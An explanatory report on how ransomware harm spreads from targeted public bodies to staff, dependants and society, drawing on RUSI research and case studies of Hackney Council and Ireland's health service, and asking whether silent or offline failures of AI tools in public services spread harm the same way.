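# How Harm Spreads from Ransomware Attacks, and Whether AI Failures Spread Harm the Same Way

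## Ransomware, AI in public services, and the question of who gets hurt

Ransomware is malicious software that locks or steals an organisation's data so that the attacker can demand payment. Its victims include hospitals, schools and local councils, and when one of them loses the use of its computers, the harm reaches patients, pupils and residents as well as staff. Researchers have developed ways to trace that harm from the organisation outwards. Public bodies are also giving more of their work to artificial intelligence (AI), such as software that sorts benefit claims or writes up a social worker's visit. Those systems can fail too, with or without an attacker, and many of the same people depend on them.

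### How a ransomware attack unfolds

The word "ransomware" originally had a narrow meaning. The US government's *#StopRansomware Guide* (2023) defines it as software that encrypts files, scrambling them so that nobody can read them without a secret key. Any system that relies on the files also stops working, and the criminals demand payment for the key. *The Scourge of Ransomware* (MacColl, Hüsch and colleagues, 2024), a study for the British defence and security think tank RUSI, uses the word more broadly. Some gangs now steal data and threaten to publish it without encrypting anything, and people call that ransomware too.

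Several parties usually share the work of a ransomware attack. In the dominant business model, one group develops the software and maintains the infrastructure, and "affiliates" carry out the attacks for a percentage of the profits. Specialist brokers sell access to networks they have already broken into, and other people negotiate with victims or launder the money.

Ransomware attackers mostly break in wherever they find an opportunity. They scan the internet for machines with known flaws or badly protected remote access, or send phishing messages that trick staff into handing over a password or opening a malicious file. An organisation that has neglected its IT is therefore at particular risk, whatever its line of work. Some gangs do choose their targets, however, and MacColl and colleagues note that they often look for organisations that must deliver a service on time. A hospital, for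 example, cannot easily wait weeks for the attackers to give up.

The attackers spread quietly from the first machine through the network, gaining wider permissions. They most want a domain administrator account, which controls the computers across an organisation's network and lets them encrypt thousands of machines at once. They also look for critical systems and backups, since a victim with good backups has less reason to pay. The trade publisher TechTarget describes attackers using previously unknown software flaws to enter several sites undetected, then delaying encryption until they have spread as far as they can.

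Since late 2019, many attackers have copied a victim's data before encrypting it, so that they can threaten to publish the data as well as leave it permanently inaccessible. Security professionals call this double extortion. Backups can help a victim recover its data, but they don't prevent publication. The stolen files may also include the victim's financial records and insurance policy, which can help the criminals decide how much ransom to demand.

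The gang then encrypts the victim's data and leaves a ransom note. If the victim hesitates, the gang may name it on a public "leak site", ring its employees, or write to its customers. Some gangs also flood the victim's servers with traffic, but this is rare. The security firm Unit 42 saw it in 2% of the ransomware cases it handled in 2022, according to figures that MacColl and colleagues cite.

Recovery starts before the ransom demand is resolved. Staff disconnect machines to limit the damage, and the service continues, if it can, using a fallback, which is a manual or substitute process, often on paper. Forensic investigators, lawyers and insurers may get involved. Someone has to find out how the attackers got in, because otherwise they could enter the restored network again. IT staff then rebuild the machines and restore the data from backups, if the backups survived. If not, the organisation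 can pay and hope that the decryption key works, or reconstruct its records by hand.

MacColl and colleagues conclude that individuals downstream of the victim organisation suffer more when attackers encrypt its systems than when they steal and leak its data. They found no evidence that ransomware criminals were systematically using stolen personal data for fraud, which paid less than extortion. The evidence is qualitative and comes mainly from 42 interviews, 20 with victims and the rest with people such as investigators, insurers and police. The victims were mostly British, more often from the public sector than the private, and willing to talk. Harm from a leak may also surface years later or never be traceable to the leak. Still, the finding fits how attacks work, since a patient whose hospital cannot open her records is affected that same day.

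### Harm, and two ways for a system to fail

In this literature, harm is a deliberately broad term for any negative effect on a person or organisation, whether physical, digital, financial, psychological, reputational or social. It can fall on the operator, the organisation that runs the system that fails or is attacked. (Writers on ransomware sometimes call the criminals "operators", but this report does not.) It can also fall on dependants, the people and organisations outside the operator that rely on its service or are subject to its decisions. If a tenant is waiting for a council to pay her housing benefit, the council is the operator, and the tenant and her landlord are dependants.

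Security specialists commonly aim to protect three properties of data and systems. Availability means people can use the system when they need it. Integrity means the data are correct, complete and unaltered without permission. Confidentiality means only people entitled to see the data can see them. A ransomware gang destroys availability by encrypting data and confidentiality by stealing them. It less often damages integrity in the way that matters most for AI, which is by leaving wrong data that people trust. Encryption does alter files, but nobody mistakes a scrambled file for a genuine one, and a gang that wants money has to tell its victim what it has done.

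These properties can be used to sort failures of AI systems. An offline failure is a loss of availability, in which the system stops working and its users notice. A silent failure is a loss of integrity, in which the system keeps working but gives wrong results that nobody recognises as wrong at the time. This use of "integrity" is slightly broader than the usual one in security, where specialists worry chiefly about tampering. An AI system can be wrong without any tampering, because it learned from poor examples or misheard a word.

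Some failures don't fit neatly into this division. A chatbot that starts answering in gibberish is running but wrong, though its users notice at once, and the failure becomes an outage when staff switch it off. An AI system can also leak personal data, which is a failure of confidentiality and much closer to ordinary data theft.

### What AI does in public services

Much of the work AI does in public services is clerical. In Canada, the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Question Period Note* (2026), a briefing for the minister in charge of the federal civil service, describes AI that helps with backlogs of recalculated Employment Insurance claims and with routine, low-risk applications for passports and temporary work permits. It also mentions AI that looks for possible misuse of the state pension and for fraud in applications for temporary residence. Britain's public register of similar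 tools, *Find out how algorithmic tools are used in public organisations*, includes a fraud risk assessment for advance payments of Universal Credit, the country's main working-age benefit. It also lists a tool that suggests wording for inspection reports on children's homes and another that compares faces to check the identity of people reporting to their probation officer.

AI tools that write case notes have spread quickly. Newcastle City Council's *Magic Notes*, an entry in the British register, describes a tool that transcribes and summarises recordings made by adult social care staff and produces case notes from them. *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), by the charity CARE, cites research by the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the social effects of AI, that found 85 local authorities using such tools in social care. Imogen Parker of the institute argues in *Scribe and prejudice?*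 (2026) that the tools could give social workers considerably more time with the people in their care, but that the results could be serious if nobody reviews the output properly. CARE also mentions official records that contained false warnings of suicidal thoughts. Such errors are silent failures, because the note reads well and the next person to open the file has no particular reason to doubt it.

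Hospitals use AI to summarise patients' records and read scans. When reading scans, it typically marks a suspected bleed or tumour for a clinician to check, or moves an urgent-looking case up the queue. Health is a large part of the American total. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) counted 166 health and medical uses at the Department of Veterans Affairs alone, 45% of all the AI uses the department reported.

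Governments have also begun using AI to answer the public's questions directly. In Britain, more than 10,000 people asked GOV.UK Chat 26,000 questions about tax, benefits, visas and other services in two public pilots, according to the Government Digital Service's *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat, an AI assistant for government* (2026). The assistant's accuracy score in internal tests rose from 76% to 90%, as Government Transformation reported in *GDS reports improved accuracy and user satisfaction in GOV.UK Chat pilots*. The Government Digital Service launched the assistant in the GOV.UK app on 14 May 2026, according to *Answers in seconds, 24/7* (2026). Its answers can still be wrong, and people who ask about a visa rule usually don't know the rule, so they may not notice a mistake.

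### How much of it there is

The United States publishes the most detailed count. Its 2025 inventory, which the White House budget office completed in April 2026, lists 3,611 "use cases", or separate applications of AI. Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026) gives a rise of 105%, from 1,757 the year before, while Brookings gives 69%, which implies a starting figure of about 2,130. Part of the rise comes from changes in reporting. NASA went from 18 reported uses to 425, but its spokeswoman told FedScoop, for *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*, that the agency had changed its reporting and had made no major change in its use of AI. Without NASA, the government would still have added about 1,000 uses.

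Many of these systems are not yet in use. Global Government Forum's *Number of AI use cases in the US federal government* (2026) lists 1,818 as deployed or piloted, about half of the total. The inventory also includes retired systems and excludes the Department of Defense and the intelligence agencies.

The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Canada launches first register of AI uses in federal government* (2025) announced a register of over 400 AI systems at 42 federal institutions, from early research to full deployment. In New Zealand, the Government Digital Delivery Agency's *cross-agency survey of use cases for artificial intelligence (AI)* found 545 uses at 59 organisations, up from 272 at 70 organisations in the previous survey. Only 167 of the 545 were in operation, though that was three times as many as before. More than half of the 545 supported public-facing services, directly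 or indirectly.

Britain's register contains records on individual tools. The Government Digital Service's *Working in the open* counted just over 70 of them in May 2025. The best figure for local government comes from the Local Government Association's *State of the sector* (2025), in which 95% of the councils that replied were using or exploring AI. This is weak evidence because only a third of councils replied, and those interested in AI may have been more likely to reply.

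These figures all count systems or organisations. None measures how many people's cases pass through the systems, which one would need to know to estimate harm. A help tool for a few dozen office staff and a model that scores benefit claims across a whole country each count as one use.

The American label for risky AI systems is only partly useful for tracing harm. Agencies marked 445 uses as "high-impact", which means that the AI's output is the principal basis for a decision or action. Valerie Wirtschafter, who wrote the Brookings analysis, told FedScoop that she found this definition extremely narrow. She is surely right for this purpose, because an AI-written case note can change a decision about someone's care even though it is hardly ever the principal basis for it. Even for high-impact uses, the public record is often incomplete. Brookings found that more than 85% of those in operation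 lacked some of the required information about how the agency was managing the risks.

### How these systems differ from older automation

Governments automated decisions long before the current wave of AI, and Canada dates its first federal AI systems to 1994. Much of the older software follows rules that a person wrote. The British register still contains an example, a calculator that uses predetermined rules to work out the fees care providers in England owe. If a provider gets the wrong invoice, someone can check the rules one at a time until they find the mistake.

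Most current AI systems learn their behaviour from examples, so there may be no written rule to check. Brookings contrasts them with an ordinary database query, whose logic an administrator can trace step by step. When an AI system suggests refusing a benefit or investigating a claimant, staff may be unable to explain the suggestion or even reproduce it. The people who could investigate may also work outside the agency. Outside contractors had helped develop 72% of the deployed American systems for which agencies disclosed the origin.

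A faulty rule treats everyone in the same position alike, so the people it harms have something in common that a lawyer or journalist might spot. A learned system can be wrong about one claimant and right about another whose circumstances look almost the same. This difference is easy to overstate, because rule-based systems can also go wrong for years before anyone in charge admits it. But wrong results are harder to recognise in the newer systems, which increasingly produce fluent text that people tend to read as they would a colleague's.

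MacColl and colleagues found that harm from ransomware starts with the operator, reaches those who depend on it, and adds up across society. They based this on the accounts of people who knew that an attack had taken place. An operator whose AI system has gone offline is in much the same position, because it knows that the system has failed. It is less clear that the research can help trace harm when the system is still running and the operator believes that nothing is wrong.

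## The three orders of ransomware harm

MacColl and colleagues sort the harm from ransomware into three orders, according to who suffers it. They also sort it by type, using an earlier list of the ways cyber-attacks hurt organisations.

### Five types of harm

Agrafiotis, Nurse and colleagues (2018) wrote *A taxonomy of cyber-harms* to help organisations decide what to protect. They argued that organisations often treat each risk in isolation and overlook harms that don't look like corporate losses, such as customers' distress. Organisations are unlikely to spend money preventing harms they have never considered.

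The researchers started with kinds of harm from earlier lists and from studies of white-collar crime, and looked for each one in news articles and two public databases of cyber incidents. They dropped any harm they couldn't find there, added any they found that the list didn't cover, and merged entries that meant much the same until none were left to merge. A second researcher then sorted the material independently to check the result.

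The finished list has 57 harms of five types. Fifteen are physical or digital, ranging from an infected computer to loss of life. Sixteen are economic, such as regulatory fines and lost customers. Twelve are psychological, including anxiety and shame, and ten are reputational. Four are social, such as disruption of daily life and low morale inside the organisation.

The exact number of harm types doesn't matter much. In the University of Kent's *At least 57 negative impacts from cyber-attacks*, Jason Nurse, one of the researchers, calls 57 a "base figure". Some entries overlap. For example, a fall in the public's opinion of an organisation is listed as both reputational and social harm. Others are oddly classified, such as prosecution, which counts as physical or digital harm. Agrafiotis and colleagues also acknowledge that one can put a price on almost any harm, so adding up the types would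 count some losses twice.

The same researchers traced how one type of harm led to another in four real attacks. In 2015, for example, hackers leaked the customer records of Ashley Madison, a website for people seeking affairs. Criminals then blackmailed customers, and Toronto police reported two suicides possibly linked to the leak. Agrafiotis and colleagues concluded that how long such a sequence runs depends on how well and how quickly the people in charge respond. All four cases involved leaked data, but much of the harm from ransomware comes from losing access to data.

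### Three distances from the target

MacColl and colleagues kept the five types and added the orders. First-order harm falls on the targeted organisation and its staff. Second-order harm falls on organisations and individuals affected indirectly, such as a company's customers or the users of a public service. Third-order harm is the cumulative effect of incidents on the economy, national security and wider society. If a system fails without an attack, there is no target, but one can still count the orders outwards from the system's operator.

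Crossing the types with the first two orders gives a grid. These are some of the examples that MacColl and colleagues list.

| Type of harm | Operator (first order) | Operator's staff (first order) | Individuals outside (second order) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical or digital | Encrypted files, destroyed backups | Exhaustion, heart conditions | Disrupted surgery, worsening housing |
| Financial | Legal fees, lost income | Lost jobs, missed pay | Disrupted benefits and house sales |
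| Psychological | None listed | Stress, shame, suicidal thoughts | Anxiety, anger |
| Reputational | Lost trust from clients and regulators | Doubts about professional skill | None listed |
| Social | None listed | Strained family life | None listed |

The grid is less detailed for harms further from the target. MacColl and colleagues give no separate list for outside organisations, reasoning that a company cut off by an attack on its supplier may suffer much the same harms as the supplier. For third-order harms, they replace the five types with three headings: the economy, which includes lost output; national security, which includes the advantage that hostile states gain from sheltering the criminals; and society, which includes the possibility that people come to accept cybercrime as normal.

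The grid can leave out real harms and include ones the researchers didn't see. For example, a patient whose therapy notes appear online may well suffer in her reputation and relationships, though those cells are empty. The researchers also list price rises among the harms to individuals, although their own research found no specific evidence of them. The grid is best used as a checklist of what to look for. MacColl and colleagues say that it isn't definitive and ask others to add to it.

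### The people behind the evidence

The project, partly funded by Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, began with a review of published work. At a workshop, 26 people from fields such as insurance, law and policing then described the harms they had seen, and their accounts helped shape the interview questions. The researchers held the 42 interviews between November 2022 and March 2023. At a second workshop, 21 people discussed and checked the findings.

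Mott, Turner and colleagues (2024), in *There was a bit of PTSD*, used the same project to look more closely at operators and their staff. They count 83 different people across the interviews and workshops, since a few took part twice. They also count 18 of the interviewees as victims rather than 20, apparently because they classified a few people differently. Two researchers coded the transcripts separately and agreed closely, scoring 0.81 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. This score measures how consistently the researchers read the interviews, but it can't show whether the interviewees were right about what had caused their troubles.

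Very few of the victims came from small or medium-sized firms. MacColl and colleagues describe the victims as more often public than private, but their breakdown is almost even, with nine from government and education, ten from companies and one from a charity. Either way, public services make up a far larger share of the sample than of the economy, which is a weakness in a study of ransomware generally but useful to readers interested in public services.

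The more serious gap is that MacColl and colleagues interviewed no dependants as victims, only people who worked for organisations that the attackers had targeted directly. Their findings about patients, tenants and pupils therefore come from the operators' staff, specialists, journalists and other researchers. These sources are reasonable but likely to miss some of the harm. For example, a council officer can describe a backlog of housing claims without knowing which tenants fell behind with the rent.

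### What happens to the operator and its staff

The evidence for first-order harm is much more direct. One education provider lost access to more than 10,000 computers. At a group of schools, some teachers permanently lost 20 years of teaching materials. Ransomware can also disrupt equipment that few people think of as computers. Schools lost the use of CCTV and door controls, and another education organisation lost control of fridges and freezers that held sensitive research.

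Some of the disruption comes from the response to the attack. Several operators cut their systems off from the internet for days or weeks while they looked for the intruders, and MacColl and colleagues judge that such drastic measures can do as much harm to an organisation's work as the attack itself. Attacks also bring costs that few people would predict. A school that could no longer charge pupils for lunch had to pay for the food. A charity had to delay collecting £3 million in membership renewals by a month. Fees for outside help, such as investigators and lawyers, often far exceed the ransom demand.

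Operators worried a lot about their reputations, often more than they needed to. Clients could be sympathetic, especially if the service continued and their data were safe. Public bodies had less to fear than companies, because people can't easily switch to another council. One professional services firm found that the attack damaged its reputation more among its own employees, some of whom left.

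MacColl and colleagues found that harm to staff was mainly psychological and that organisations paid too little attention to it. IT staff were often the worst affected. They understood how serious the attack was, felt responsible for letting it happen, and worked extremely long hours to repair the damage. Some had known about weaknesses in the system and blamed themselves for not raising them more forcefully.

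Some people became physically ill. A person who coordinated a financial firm's response had a heart attack and needed surgery, and named the stress of the incident as a key cause. At a charity, one member of the response team spent several days in hospital after failing to look after themselves, and the team's coordinator went to an emergency department with palpitations after drinking too much coffee and too little water. One business owner described coming close to suicide, and a law enforcement officer knew of an IT worker who had taken their own life after an attack.

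These accounts show that severe harm to IT staff can follow a ransomware attack, but not how often it does or how many of the illnesses would have occurred anyway. The interviewees had agreed to talk about a bad experience, and the researchers had no comparison group of similar staff whose employers hadn't been attacked. Most of the physical harm was milder, and lost sleep was the most common complaint.

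Staff outside the response team suffered in other ways. At one manufacturer, employees were told not to mention the attack, so they made up excuses when customers kept phoning to ask what was wrong. Elsewhere, the hackers had used an employee's account through no fault of the employee, who left after colleagues kept mentioning it. Staff could also lose money, for example if their employer restored personnel records from an old backup and missed a recent pay rise.

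Harm to staff often harms the operator in turn. The coordinator at the financial firm told Mott and colleagues that the company should have given its core IT staff paid time off once the worst was over. It didn't, and months of sick leave followed.

### What makes an attack easier or harder to bear

The same attack can harm one organisation much more than another. In *Your Data is Stolen and Encrypted*, a follow-up study for RUSI, Hüsch and Mott attribute the difference to when the attack comes, how well the organisation has prepared, how well its staff got on beforehand, which outside firms it hires, and how it communicates.

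Timing is partly luck. Some employers had paid their staff just before the attack, and a school attacked during the holidays has less to lose than one attacked during exams. Organisations have more control over how they prepare, but the preparation has to suit this kind of crisis. An IT director in education recalled a colleague who proposed writing the continuity plan in Excel and emailing it round, even though the systems were down. By contrast, a public body that had bought a separate video platform for home working during the pandemic could still hold meetings on it while its own systems were down.

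An attack tends to magnify existing relations among staff. Mott and colleagues heard of teams that pulled together and even enjoyed the urgency. They also heard of one where four IT workers resigned as soon as the worst was over because the head of security had been a tyrant. Food and rest were surprisingly important. One security chief was grateful for a new freezer full of ice cream for the people working overnight.

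Insured victims valued the access to experts that came with their policies as much as the money. The director of a tiny firm believed that without insurance the business would have closed and the family home would have been up for sale. Bad help could make matters worse. One investigator estimated that in about half of recent cases the victim had called someone else first, often its usual IT supplier.

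Public authorities helped victims in some ways but also added to their strain. Hüsch and Mott report that victims expected little technical help from the police but felt abandoned when nobody returned their calls. Many didn't know when the National Cyber Security Centre would step in. The data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, could prolong the strain. One school leader answered 63 supplementary questions, then received seven more about six months later, five of which the school had already answered. Two years after the attack, the case was still open.

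All of this advice is based on what participants believed had helped. Organisations that buy insurance may also be better run in other ways, so the insurance may have helped less than participants thought. The advice is also almost entirely about the operator and its staff. Counselling for the IT team is a good idea, but it doesn't help a tenant waiting for her housing benefit. A workable fallback might help both the team and the tenant.

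### What happens to dependants

The most common second-order harm in these studies is the loss of a service. A senior official at one council recalled that residents "couldn't pay their rent" because the attack had disrupted their benefits. MacColl and colleagues also cite delayed housing repairs after the attack on Hackney Council in London and interrupted cancer treatment after the attack on Ireland's health service.

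Their finding that encryption hurts individuals downstream more than data theft does partly reflects how little stolen personal data are worth to criminals. A ransomware negotiator valued one person's stolen record at one to four dollars, and only if someone had put the data into a form buyers could use. Lawyers and forensic experts with specialist software can need weeks or months just to work out what a stolen collection contains.

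Victims also seem more likely to pay over encryption than over data theft, though the evidence is one negotiator's estimate. The negotiator told Mott and colleagues that about 70% of victims paid when encryption was the serious problem, compared with about 30% when only data theft was. What operators will pay to avoid is also only a rough guide to what hurts those who depend on them.

But stolen data can do terrible harm to some people. Criminals who stole records from a Finnish therapy provider then blackmailed its patients. After attacking schools in Minneapolis, criminals published reports about pupils that described sexual assaults and domestic violence. Interviewees also feared that data stolen from a law firm could reveal the new addresses of people who had fled abusive partners. The finding still holds for dependants as a group, because encryption reliably disrupts the lives of everyone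 who needs the service, while a leak does little measurable harm to most of them, though it may do irreparable harm to a few.

MacColl and colleagues also conclude that second- and third-order harms fall disproportionately on people who are already vulnerable, such as patients, schoolchildren and those who rely on benefits or social care. Their evidence is a collection of cases, many from public services, whose users are already more likely to be poor or ill. They didn't compare the harm to vulnerable people with the harm to everyone else. Still, it would be surprising if they were wrong, because a household without savings is less able to wait a month for a late payment and may not be able to buy food.

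Dependants often know less about the incident than the operator does, and in the early stages the operator may know very little. A lawyer who advises on data breaches thought a dependent company could be in a slightly worse position than the supplier under attack, because it had to make decisions while waiting for information from the supplier. Some suppliers try to hide the attack altogether. The manufacturer's customers were hearing excuses on the telephone while the press was reporting the attack, and they read about it there.

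### What the orders measure

The order of a harm indicates only how far removed the sufferer is from the target, not when the harm occurs or how severe it is. A hospital may cancel a patient's operation within hours of an attack, which is second-order harm, while a legal bill that reaches the hospital two years later is first-order harm. The heart attack at the financial firm was also first-order, and it was worse than the second-order harm of a customer's irritation at being unable to log in.

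Even that distance can be hard to determine. MacColl and colleagues point out that a sole trader and their business are practically the same victim. A council employee who also rents a council flat may suffer first-order harm at work and second-order harm at home from the same attack.

The third order differs in kind from the other two because it is defined as a total over many incidents, so tracing one victim's troubles a step further does not lead to it. Some of the examples strain this definition. An official from a developing country described a single long attack that disabled the customs system, after which imports and exports stopped and fruit rotted at the docks. One attack can evidently do national damage, though the damage was still the sum of many spoiled cargoes and missed deliveries.

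The third order is a total, so it partly repeats the other two. MacColl and colleagues list reduced financial reserves as a first-order harm to the operator, and the loss of public bodies' reserves as a third-order harm to society. When one council spent most of its reserves on recovery, the loss belonged in both lists. This overlap is harmless in a description of an attack's consequences, but anyone estimating the attack's cost would have to avoid counting the money twice.

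Such estimates are a long way off in any case. Britain's National Crime Agency has estimated that fewer than 10% of victims report ransomware to the national fraud and cybercrime centre. Operators rarely work out their own long-term losses, and several interviewees said their organisations simply wanted to move on.

Harm can also spread back to the target. After criminals leaked photographs of patients from before and after cosmetic surgery, some of the patients sued the provider. Their distress was second-order harm, and the resulting legal costs were first-order harm. Similarly, a supplier of kitchen equipment to fast-food restaurants stood to lose contracts worth millions of pounds unless it was working again within hours or days, because its customers couldn't tolerate broken fryers.

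The order also doesn't count the steps between the attacked organization and the person harmed. Suppose attackers encrypt the systems of a laboratory that tests blood for a hospital. The hospital can't get its results, so it postpones a patient's operation. She is two steps from the laboratory, but her harm is second-order, just as it would be if she had used the laboratory directly. Someone trying to protect her would still need to know about the hospital, because it might have been able to send the samples to another laboratory.

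## Drawing one incident as a graph of harms

Sorting harms by order shows who suffered in an attack, but not how the harm reached them. In *It's more than just money*, Pattnaik, Nurse and colleagues (2023) developed a way to draw this route. They used others' published accounts of an attack to list its harms, then drew an arrow from each harm to the ones it led to. The work is part of the same project as the three orders and involved several of the same researchers.

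### Points and arrows

The drawing is a directed, unweighted graph, written G = (V, E). V is the set of points, each of which is a harm observed in the incident. E is the set of arrows. An arrow (p, q) means that, according to the sources, harm p caused or otherwise led to harm q. "Directed" means that each arrow runs one way, and "unweighted" means that every arrow counts the same.

If ransomware locks the systems of a laboratory that tests blood for a hospital, the hospital may have to postpone a patient's operation because it doesn't have the test results. The set of harms, V, then contains the locked systems, the missing results and the postponed operation. The set of arrows, E, contains one arrow from the locked systems to the missing results and another from the missing results to the postponed operation. A harm chain is a path along these arrows, so we can count the steps from the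 locked systems to the postponed operation.

A graph can also show one harm with several causes or several consequences. If the missing results kept another patient in hospital for an extra night, a third arrow would lead to him. The main practical benefit of the method is that it can show where a single measure would protect several people. An agreement with a second laboratory would get the hospital its results and protect both patients.

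### From published reports to arrows

Pattnaik and colleagues chose eight well-publicised incidents that were at least three months old and in sectors that ransomware gangs often attack. The victims were the British and Irish health services, Hackney Council in London, the city government of Atlanta, schools in Britain and Los Angeles, the American fuel company Colonial Pipeline, and the currency exchange firm Travelex. For each incident, they searched the web for the victim's name together with the name of the gang or its software. They collected audits, news articles and academic papers, then coded them by four rules.

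The simplest rule covers harms that a source states outright. The coder records them, using the earlier list of 57 harms as a guide.

Another rule is that when a source only implies a harm, the coder picks the closest label. One article about Hackney said some residents were "still waiting for payments for various benefits", and the researchers recorded this as "Financial loss to residents". This takes some judgement, since a late payment isn't necessarily a financial loss.

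The coder also groups similar harms. In one passage about Ireland, community health staff couldn't see appointment lists, contact details, patients' histories, treatment plans and other records. The researchers recorded this as a single harm, "Loss/unavailable clinical data", because a separate point for each kind of record would have made the graph unreadable.

The last rule produces the arrows. When the coder finds a harm, they look in the same text for anything it triggered. In Ireland, health service staff lost their email. This delayed the registration of births, which in turn delayed child benefit for newborn babies. The researchers drew an arrow from "Unavailable non-clinical system" to "Disrupted/delayed non-clinical services". The late child benefit is a further step along the same path.

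Two researchers coded every article separately. The team then discussed the results, and a group of four checked a sample and settled any differences. The team doesn't report how often the two coders agreed before the discussion, so it is hard to know how similar another pair's graph would be.

### Hackney Council, October 2020

The paper prints only two of the eight graphs, and one is for Hackney. Criminals attacked the council on 11 October 2020. They got in through a dormant account with an insecure password, according to the ICO's *London Borough of Hackney reprimanded following cyber-attack* (2024). They encrypted 440,000 files, affecting at least 280,000 people, and deleted a tenth of the council's backup before staff could stop them.

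The graph begins with the compromised systems and lost data. These disrupted the council's internal work, which delayed or stopped its services to the public. The graph then leads to a backlog of work, the cost of recovery, and residents who were worried, unable to buy essentials or forced to change their plans. With other records, we can follow some of these paths to particular people.

The path to unpaid benefits is the best documented. The damage looked small in the first days, when the Hackney Gazette reported that 184 households had received their housing benefit three working days late and that the council expected to pay nearly 5,000 others as normal. People whose circumstances had changed fared worse, because the council could not update their claims. The Local Government and Social Care Ombudsman's *London Borough of Hackney (21 006 884)* records that the council had no working benefit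 systems until the end of May 2021.

One of these people was a mother whom the ombudsman calls Miss B in the Local Government and Social Care Ombudsman's *London Borough of Hackney (20 010 923)* (2021). She sent the council proof of her son's disability allowance on 9 October 2020, two days before the attack. The council didn't revise her claim until July 2021, and it backdated the change only to the end of March. When the ombudsman decided the case that October, the council still owed her an estimated £1,100 for the earlier months. Meanwhile, it had advised her to keep paying council tax at a rate that was already too high.

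Miss B's path is: locked benefit system → claim not updated → benefit underpaid → severe hardship → worse mental health. The ombudsman found that she had suffered severe hardship, but only recorded her own statement about her mental health. On a harm graph, the last two arrows would look equally certain.

The attack plausibly slowed repairs, but the path from the attack to unrepaired homes is harder to establish. MacColl and colleagues cite press reports of a home that had damp, mould and leaks after the council lost access to the property's records. Nine months after the attack, tenants still couldn't use the online repairs form and had to phone instead, according to Inside Housing's *Council housing services still affected by cyberattack nine months on* (2021).

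But the attack wasn't the only cause. The Housing Ombudsman, which settles disputes between tenants and social landlords, investigated the council for its *Special Report on Hackney Council* (2025). The council told the investigators that it had a backlog of 7,000 repairs after Covid-19. It also blamed the attack for its poor records, but its own staff said many of the problems with data and systems were older. Of the 49 cases the investigators analysed, 76% involved poor record-keeping, far more than the 30% in which correspondence mentioned the attack. The attack may have affected some of the other cases without anyone mentioning it.

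The Housing Ombudsman also concluded that "indecision and drift" had delayed the recovery. The council had been building its own housing management system before the attack and continued until 2023, when it decided to buy one instead. It signed the contract in December 2024, according to BBC's *Hackney Council still addressing 2020 cyber attack*. In the meantime, staff relied on spreadsheets and allocated some repairs on Post-it notes. The attack therefore contributed to the state of the homes, but the longer a repair went undone, the more the council's own management contributed to the delay.

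The loss of social care hurt people more directly. MacColl and colleagues quote a disabled resident who told a journalist that the attack had cut her off from care for several months: "I could not wash myself."

In another case, the lost records prevented anyone from finding out whether harm had occurred. The Local Government and Social Care Ombudsman was looking into allegations that a severely disabled man had suffered abuse and neglect. The council could no longer open his assessments, care plans or safeguarding records, so the investigator gave up, as *London Borough of Hackney (20 003 332)* (2021) explains. (That decision dates the attack to January 2020, nine months too early, so even official documents need checking against others.)

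Pattnaik and colleagues put the cost of recovery at nearly £12 million, but the full cost must be higher. Hackney Citizen's *Cyber attack recovery effort cost Hackney Council over £12m last year* (2022) reported £12.2 million for a single financial year, including £572,000 for the housing register and £152,000 for the social care records system. The council was still replacing systems two years later.

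### Ireland's health service, May 2021

The other printed graph covers the attack on the Health Service Executive (HSE), which provides Ireland's public health services. Its main source is PwC's *Conti cyber attack on the HSE* (2021), a review that the HSE's board commissioned. PwC examined more than 2,500 documents and other records and spoke to over 190 people.

The attack started with a phishing email. On 18 March 2021, someone opened the malicious Excel file attached to it. The attackers were inside the network for eight weeks before they encrypted its systems with Conti ransomware in the early hours of 14 May.

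Next, to stop the attackers, the HSE itself switched off all its IT systems and disconnected the national health network from the internet. *Financial impact of cyber security attack* (2022), by Ireland's state auditor, the Comptroller and Auditor General, notes that the shutdown affected every HSE system, encrypted or not. Some hospitals run by independent bodies kept their own systems largely intact and suffered mainly because they lost access to the national ones.

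That morning, 31 of the country's 54 acute hospitals announced that they were cancelling at least some services. Radiotherapy stopped at five centres. Hospitals couldn't open the treatment plans of cancer patients who were partway through treatment, and couldn't safely continue without new scans. Some hospitals arranged the scans at nearby private facilities. According to MacColl and colleagues, the attack disrupted cancer treatment for 513 patients.

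Most of the problems were more mundane. Staff carried handwritten forms to laboratories, where somebody typed them in. This was slower and made mistakes more likely. At one hospital, staff didn't know how to process patients who arrived without their appointment letters. A surgeon rang a GP to ask where a patient was, even though the patient had already had the operation.

The harm was widespread, but emergency care continued, the ambulance service was unaffected, and the online vaccination system was down for only a few hours. Although the HSE had refused to pay, the attackers posted a decryption key within a week. Decrypting all the servers still took until 21 September.

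The HSE spent €51 million on the attack in 2021, including €14 million in capital expenditure. The total excludes the costs of independently run hospitals and the time staff spent keeping paper records and later typing them up.

Nobody could say how much the attack had damaged patients' health. PwC found too little data, partly because staff were still working through the paper records. The attack's effects were also hard to separate from those of Covid-19 and a shortage of consultants. The public hospitals couldn't even supply complete waiting lists, so the country published none for June 2021.

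The HSE can also be a dependant. In July 2026 it temporarily stopped issuing medical cards and long-term illness cards because of an attack on the company that printed them (The Irish Times, *HSE pauses issuing some services, including medical and long-term illness cards*, 2026). A graph of that incident would start at that company, with the HSE one step away.

### What the incidents have in common

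Pattnaik and colleagues found that the chains often started with harm to technology or finances and ended with harm to people. In the Hackney graph, six of the eight harms furthest to the right affected residents or staff. Early harm to technology is expected, since ransomware attacks computers. The later harm to people is more informative, because an organisation that assesses only its servers and budget will miss it. However, the graph includes only harms that the sources recorded, so it may leave out later ones, such as a resident who can't buy food borrowing money or falling ill.

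People's reactions can extend a chain of harm. After the attack on Colonial Pipeline in 2021, the company's fuel pipelines shut down and petrol became scarce. Drivers panicked and bought more than usual, and prices rose. One car carrying four cans of petrol burst into flames, though nobody died. The panic buying presumably made the shortage worse, in which case the graph has a loop between the two.

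Precautions can also cause harm. In 2017, the WannaCry ransomware hit Britain's National Health Service (NHS). Pattnaik and colleagues report that 46 NHS trusts, the bodies that run hospitals and other services, escaped infection but shut down for fear of it, and suffered the same harms as the infected trusts. Some of those that shut down could no longer get online to use the "kill switch" that would have stopped the attack.

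Nobody knows how many more machines the attackers would have reached if these trusts and the HSE had stayed connected, so we can't conclude that disconnecting was a mistake. But separating the harm caused by a precautionary shutdown from the harm caused by the attack itself helps in deciding how to limit both. A hospital can prepare for a shutdown by practising it and deciding in advance which systems it can safely leave running.

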